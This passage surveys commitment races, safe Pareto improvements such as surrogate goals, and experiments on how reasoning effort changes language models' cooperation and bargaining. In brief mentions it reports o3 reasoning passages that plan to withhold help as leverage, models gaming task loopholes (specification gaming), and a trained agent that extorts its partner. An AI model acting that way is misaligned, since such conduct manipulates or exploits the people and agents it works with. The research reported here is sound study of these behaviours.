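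A policy of resisting threats also works only if the other side takes it into account. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this in 1984 with two people on a desert island. One enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats and letting the master know. But one day the master forgets this and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The slave ignores it, and the master blows up the island, killing them both.

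In the forum discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a critic argued that smart agents will solve the problem by adopting policies that make threats unprofitable. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk replied that this deters only opponents who know the policy. An opponent may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASI) would not need to hurry. Each could think as long as it likes before looking at the other's commitment, provided it doesn't use so much computation that others can't work out its decision. It could then choose a moderate demand, with penalties that grow with the overlap between the two demands.

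For example, suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything above 49% that the other takes. It then destroys a further half point of the other's share for every percentage point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6 points in total when their demands overlap by 2 points.

The second penalty discourages greed. Without it, an agent that demanded 70% from an opponent demanding 51% would get 49%, the same as if it had demanded 49%. With it, the greedy agent gets 28% and the opponent gets 9%. Large misjudgements therefore leave both agents with much less. For example, two demands of 60% would leave each agent with only 20%.

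The author soon worried that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing, and so put the chance that the solution works at 75%. Three days later, the author found a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could decide to give way to any opponent that committed before being able to foresee this exception. The exception avoids some damaging fights and doesn't encourage anyone to commit, since it excludes opponents who knew about it. But if agents make this exception, committing without thinking can be advantageous again. The author still thought that gradual penalties might keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

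### Commitments that take effect after a delay

If agents do rush to commit, a delay could give them time to reconsider. One proposal uses a public registry with the following rules.

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, such as one minute.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Anyone who finds out the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has a reason to keep it secret.
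3. An agent that registered later may make its decision depend on an earlier agent's decision, but not the other way round.

Suppose Alice and Bob both register a commitment to go straight in Chicken, Alice a second before Bob. Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice can't make her decision depend on his, and she has good reason to expect him to take the safe option, so she keeps her commitment. She goes straight and Bob swerves. Bob could also use the minute to propose something better for both, such as stopping both cars and paying Alice for her trouble. An additional rule lets Alice withdraw on condition that he keeps his word.

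The agents still race to register first, but they have time to think before their commitments become binding. The main difficulty is getting everyone to use the registry, because an agent can avoid the delay by committing elsewhere. Bob might also refuse to withdraw because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. And an agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to submit it, which would make the decision credible without giving anyone the proof they need to cancel it.

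### Revising a commitment after an unforeseen discovery

An agent that commits early may later discover a possibility it had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, proposes that the agent should then revise its original beliefs to include that possibility and use them to reassess its commitment. The agent may change its mind because it has become aware of a new possibility, but not merely because it has learned which possibility is real.

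In *Open-minded updatelessness*, an agent called Alice becomes aware that the predictor may be "crazy". Suppose she has committed to paying in the game with the digit of pi, and a crazy predictor would reward only agents that refuse. She asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. If it is below 45%, paying is still the better policy, but if it is higher, she should drop her commitment. When she compares the two policies, she treats odd and even digits as equally likely, even if she already knows that the digit is even.

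*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024; UDT stands for updateless decision theory) also supports this approach. Demski, who proposed policy selection under the name abramdemski, begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which repeated requests all depend on a single coin toss.

The method requires distinguishing between becoming aware of a possibility and getting evidence about it, which may be hard in practice. It also makes commitments less firm, since an opponent could try to talk the agent out of one by pointing out possibilities it had missed. Soto sees the method as a way to find better partial commitments, but doesn't think it removes the trade-off between learning and commitment.

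### Reducing the damage when demands collide

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Even if the agents disagree about what is fair and keep their incompatible demands, they can make a failure to agree less harmful.

One version uses a surrogate goal, an idea that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld. A company might build a negotiating program that prioritizes protecting a worthless stone slightly more than protecting the company's factories. An extortionist would then threaten the stone. The program gives in as often as it would if the factories were threatened, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the company loses only the stone.

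Another version replaces war with a simulation. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Suppose a real war would destroy most of the resource and leave each with 10%. If they simulate the war instead and agree to honour the result, a draw could give each 50%.

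However, an agent that no longer fears war may demand more. Suppose it can get 50% for certain by asking for half. If it asks for 60%, the opponent may give way or fight. When a fight leaves the agent with 10%, asking for 60% gives it more on average only if the opponent gives way more than 80% of the time. If the fight is simulated and leaves it with 50%, any chance that the opponent will give way makes 60% the better demand. An opponent who foresees this may refuse to take part in the simulation.

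DiGiovanni describes two assurances that such an opponent might want. The first is that the agent would make the same demand if the opponent refused to take part. The second is that it would make the same demand even if it had known about the refusal before setting its demand. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have settled on 50% if it had known there would be no simulation, offers only the first assurance. Whether the second is necessary is an open question.

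Opponents who refuse to take part might also bargain harder, and agents might insist on different substitutes for war, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents can avoid all these risks if they choose their commitments independently, can check how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect opponents who refuse to take part to punish those who do. The choices are not independent if one agent can announce its commitment before the other chooses. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need independence, but says it requires closer checking.

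Checking what another agent would have done in different circumstances may be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check just by watching the game. In disarmament, for example, a player promises not to use certain actions, and anyone can see if the player breaks the promise.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda therefore includes testing whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent such improvements later. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to run these tests. The Center on Long-Term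 Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial results, a benchmark under development, and a staff shortage that is holding the work back.

Surrogate goals may also work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitments about bargaining. A program that already values the stone has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because a threat to the stone would matter to it. If the company fixes the demands before building the program, the company has less reason to moderate them, because it doesn't care what happens to the stone.

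## What extra reasoning does to language models in games

Most of the work on how long an agent should think before acting is theoretical, because experimenters can't easily make people think twice as hard. Language models are easier to control. They reason by writing a "chain of thought" before they answer, made of tokens (words or parts of words) that each take time and money to produce. An experimenter can measure how much a model computes by counting tokens, and can often change the amount with a setting.

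### Turning reasoning up and down

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to use more computation on an answer. A model can write a longer chain of thought, produce several answers in parallel, search a tree of possible steps, or correct its work over several turns. Most experiments with games use the chain of thought. Experimenters control it by asking for a number of steps, capping the number of tokens, or choosing between low, medium and high effort. They remove it by switching off the model's thinking mode or supplying an empty reasoning section, so the model answers directly.

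These controls don't precisely set how much a model reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found only a modest correlation between the amount of reasoning they requested and the amount the models produced.

Reasoning can make a model take much longer to respond. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took an average of 25.89 seconds, compared with 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o, which answers directly. Cost also limits research on reasoning models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran most of their simulations five times but could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort.

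### Training a model to stop

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to take this cost into account. They scored each chain of thought as

log P(right answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(right answer, given the question alone) − 0.1 × (number of tokens).

This formula is the value of a computation, with the log-probability of the right answer in place of expected utility. Under it, ten more tokens are worth writing only if they multiply the probability of the right answer by at least 2.7.

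1. The model writes four chains of thought for each question.
2. The training program scores them and keeps those that beat the average for that question.
3. It trains the original model on the chains it kept, then repeats the process with the improved model, for five rounds in all.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, then scored 63.5% on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, using 146 tokens on average. With an older method that rewards only correct answers, it scored 61.9% using 215 tokens. The trained models also wrote less on questions they could answer without reasoning, so they had learned more than just to be brief. Newer commercial models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, have built-in adjustable reasoning.

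A reward like this can't teach a model that others may respond to its thinking. Every training question has a fixed right answer, so the strategic effect of a computation is always zero. In the card game, a model that had learned perfectly from this reward would still compute the digit of pi in front of player 2 if doing so took little enough effort, because knowing the colour improves its guess.

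### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Extra reasoning can also make a model's answers worse when there is no other player. Gema and colleagues told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget grew.

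When the models set their own reasoning length, the drop in accuracy was sometimes much larger. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. This is weaker evidence that length causes the errors, because a model may write more on questions it would get wrong anyway. R1 showed no such drop when the experimenters set the reasoning budget.

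In another task, models had to predict students' grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of real students largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did no harm.

Similar errors occur in games. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lose nothing by helping each other, and unconditional cooperation works better than any attempt to trade favours. Even so, 39.3% of OpenAI o3's private reasoning passages contained plans to withhold help or use it as leverage. The figure was zero for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

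Reasoning may also remove errors. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Older models without extended reasoning cooperated about 60% of the time, while Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always did. Even with reduced reasoning, the newer models did better than the older ones, so part of the improvement probably comes from training.

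### Cooperation between models that reason

Li and Shirado studied games in which cooperating benefits others at the player's own expense. In one, four players each keep 100 points or contribute them to a common pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four players. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33% when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning.

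They also compared pairs of models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who would receive 200. The table shows how often each model gave the points away in 100 trials.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95 | 16 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 3 | 0 |
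| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on** | 100 | 96 |

In the first three rows, the two models also differ in their training. Only the Claude row compares one model with and without its thinking mode, and the change there is small. The experiment with 15 steps also used a single model, GPT-4o, but the model wrote the steps itself, and one list ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". The instructions didn't tell the model what to aim for, so the extra steps may have changed its goal as well as its calculations.

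Cooperating less isn't a mistake for a player who only wants points. At the rates in the table, the average payoffs would be as follows, with the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player uses GPT-4o | Second player uses o1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First player uses GPT-4o** | 195, 195 | 37, 274 |
| **First player uses o1** | 274, 37 | 116, 116 |

Choosing a model is therefore a prisoner's dilemma too. Each player does better with o1 whichever model the other uses, but both would do better if neither used it than if both did. Reasoning raises the payoff of the player who does it but lowers the other player's payoff by more.

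In a repeated version of the four-player game, groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, and groups of o1 earned 740. (These figures seem to be a group's total gain beyond its starting points, with a maximum possible gain of 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o contributed less often as the game went on. GPT-4o was responding to low contributions, as it might with any free-rider, and had no information about how much its partners reasoned.

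### One model at different levels of effort

An experimenter can isolate the effect of reasoning by changing only how the model reasons and keeping the model, rules and history the same. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses this design with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied o3-mini's reasoning effort in a game with seven players and 15 rounds. In each round, players could contribute up to 20 tokens of the game's currency to a common pool, which grew by 60% before being shared out. Players could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Without punishments, average earnings per round would be 40 + 0.6x tokens, where x is the average contribution, so they would range from 40 if nobody contributed to 52 if everyone contributed everything.

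| Effort | Average contribution | Earnings without punishments | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| **Medium** | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| **High** | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

With more reasoning effort, the players contributed more but earned less. Punishment probably explains the lower earnings, since a player who spends one token on it takes three from the target, and all four are lost. Players gave about one punishment for every five rewards at low effort, and nearly one for every reward at high effort. The extra reasoning may have led them into feuds that lowered their earnings, but the high-effort results come from a single run.

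More reasoning effort helped in bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had GPT-5.2 play both a buyer and a seller negotiating a quantity and a payment. They ran 240 negotiations at each level of effort, and all of them ended in a deal.

| Effort | Rounds to agree | Share of possible value left after delay | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 2.95 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
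| **Medium** | 2.68 | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| **High** | 2.53 | 78.5% | 36.5% |

The improvement from low to medium effort is statistically significant for both speed and value, but the further improvement at high effort is not. The differences in the buyer's share could be due to chance. Liang and Xu measure delay in rounds, so a model isn't penalized for taking longer within a round. If long reasoning delayed a real deal, some of the gain would disappear.

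Knowing more about a partner doesn't reliably help a model bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating models what the other side valued. The models described those preferences accurately in their reasoning, but often used the knowledge to make concessions without getting enough in return. The loss comes from the negotiator using the information badly, so it can occur even when the partner doesn't know the negotiator has it.

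*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 25 models in 38 games, in which a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5% in its thinking version. The corresponding figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 39.3% and 39.8%. The 38 games included Chicken, but these comparisons cover only games of cooperation.

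Turning reasoning on may also have a different effect from increasing it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how often models exploit loopholes in their tasks. All the models exploited loopholes more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although for half the difference was within the margin of error. But the two Claude models exploited loopholes at least as often with no reasoning as at any level of effort.

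### Reasoning about a long history

In Halpern and Pass's repeated prisoner's dilemma, free memory destroys cooperation because it lets players count down to the last round. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that memory can also harm cooperation when players don't know which round will be last. Copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds.

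Showing models more of the past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. Preventing the models from reasoning before they chose often made the decline smaller.

The content of the history matters more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long one full of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. A single defection remains in the real history for many rounds, and the model's reasoning keeps leading to retaliation.

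The effect of reasoning also depends on what the model reasons about. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from one game. When the model could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rate then rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. However, 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to reason about long-term benefits.

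These losses are hard to assign to a single cause. A model that dwells on an old defection is reasoning badly, but its partner then retaliates, which gives both of them better reasons to defect.

### Partners that exploit an agent's thinking

A negative strategic effect requires a partner that changes its play because it knows what the model computes. de Melo and colleagues found behaviour that such a partner could exploit. Their models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 3. If only one player defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 2. Against a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected.

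Claude cooperates in the last round, so a partner who knew it was facing Claude could defect then and collect 7. A partner who knew it was facing GPT-5.2 could expect it to defect in the last round and defect too. That would reduce GPT-5.2's payoff in that round from 7 to 3. The partner might then also defect a round earlier, and cooperation could start to unravel. De Melo and colleagues point out that an informed partner could time its defection, but the partners in their study followed fixed scripts, so none of them did.

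The clearest case of exploitation comes from much smaller AI systems. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

1. They trained an agent against many simple strategies until it could recognise its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, cooperating enough to keep it cooperating but taking a larger share of the payoffs.
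3. They then trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

Halpern and Pass's payoffs show why an adaptable agent is vulnerable. Suppose an extortionist cooperates 80% of the time with a partner who always cooperates, and always defects against any other partner. The partner's best response is to always cooperate, which earns an average of 1.4, since resisting would earn at most −3. The extortionist averages 3.4, more than the 3 it would get from full cooperation. It couldn't extort a partner known to insist on equal treatment.

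This strategic effect comes from adapting to observed moves, not from computation alone. The extortionist also discovered the weakness over many training games, without being told how its partner worked. The vulnerability can also help produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues found that agents learned to cooperate when trained against a mixture of simple strategies and other learning agents. When the agents were told whom they were facing, they no longer had to work it out during the game, and they ended up defecting.

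### A partner that knows the reasoning budget

None of the language-model experiments above tells a partner how much a model is reasoning and then measures whether the partner takes advantage of it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, for example, players saw each other's moves but not each other's reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) comes closer by describing to a model how sophisticated its opponent is and letting the model look up that opponent's past choices.

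Models can respond strongly to what they are told about each other. Liang and Xu told both negotiators how patient each side was, and these figures accounted for 90% of the explainable variation in how they divided the gains. An experimenter could announce reasoning budgets in the same way, for example by telling player 2 in the card game whether player 1 has enough tokens to compute the digit of pi. If the theory is right, player 2 should contradict player 1's guess less often when the budget is large, and player 1 should earn less.

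Even then, a low budget would work as a commitment only if the partner could verify it. The partner can't see an instruction not to think, and the model may not follow it. Whoever runs the model can also raise the budget before the next move.

Partners may also struggle to keep up with changes in a model's behavior between versions. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Li and Shirado compared models that have since been replaced by their developers. If a partner learned to exploit one version, the same strategy could fail or backfire after the next update.
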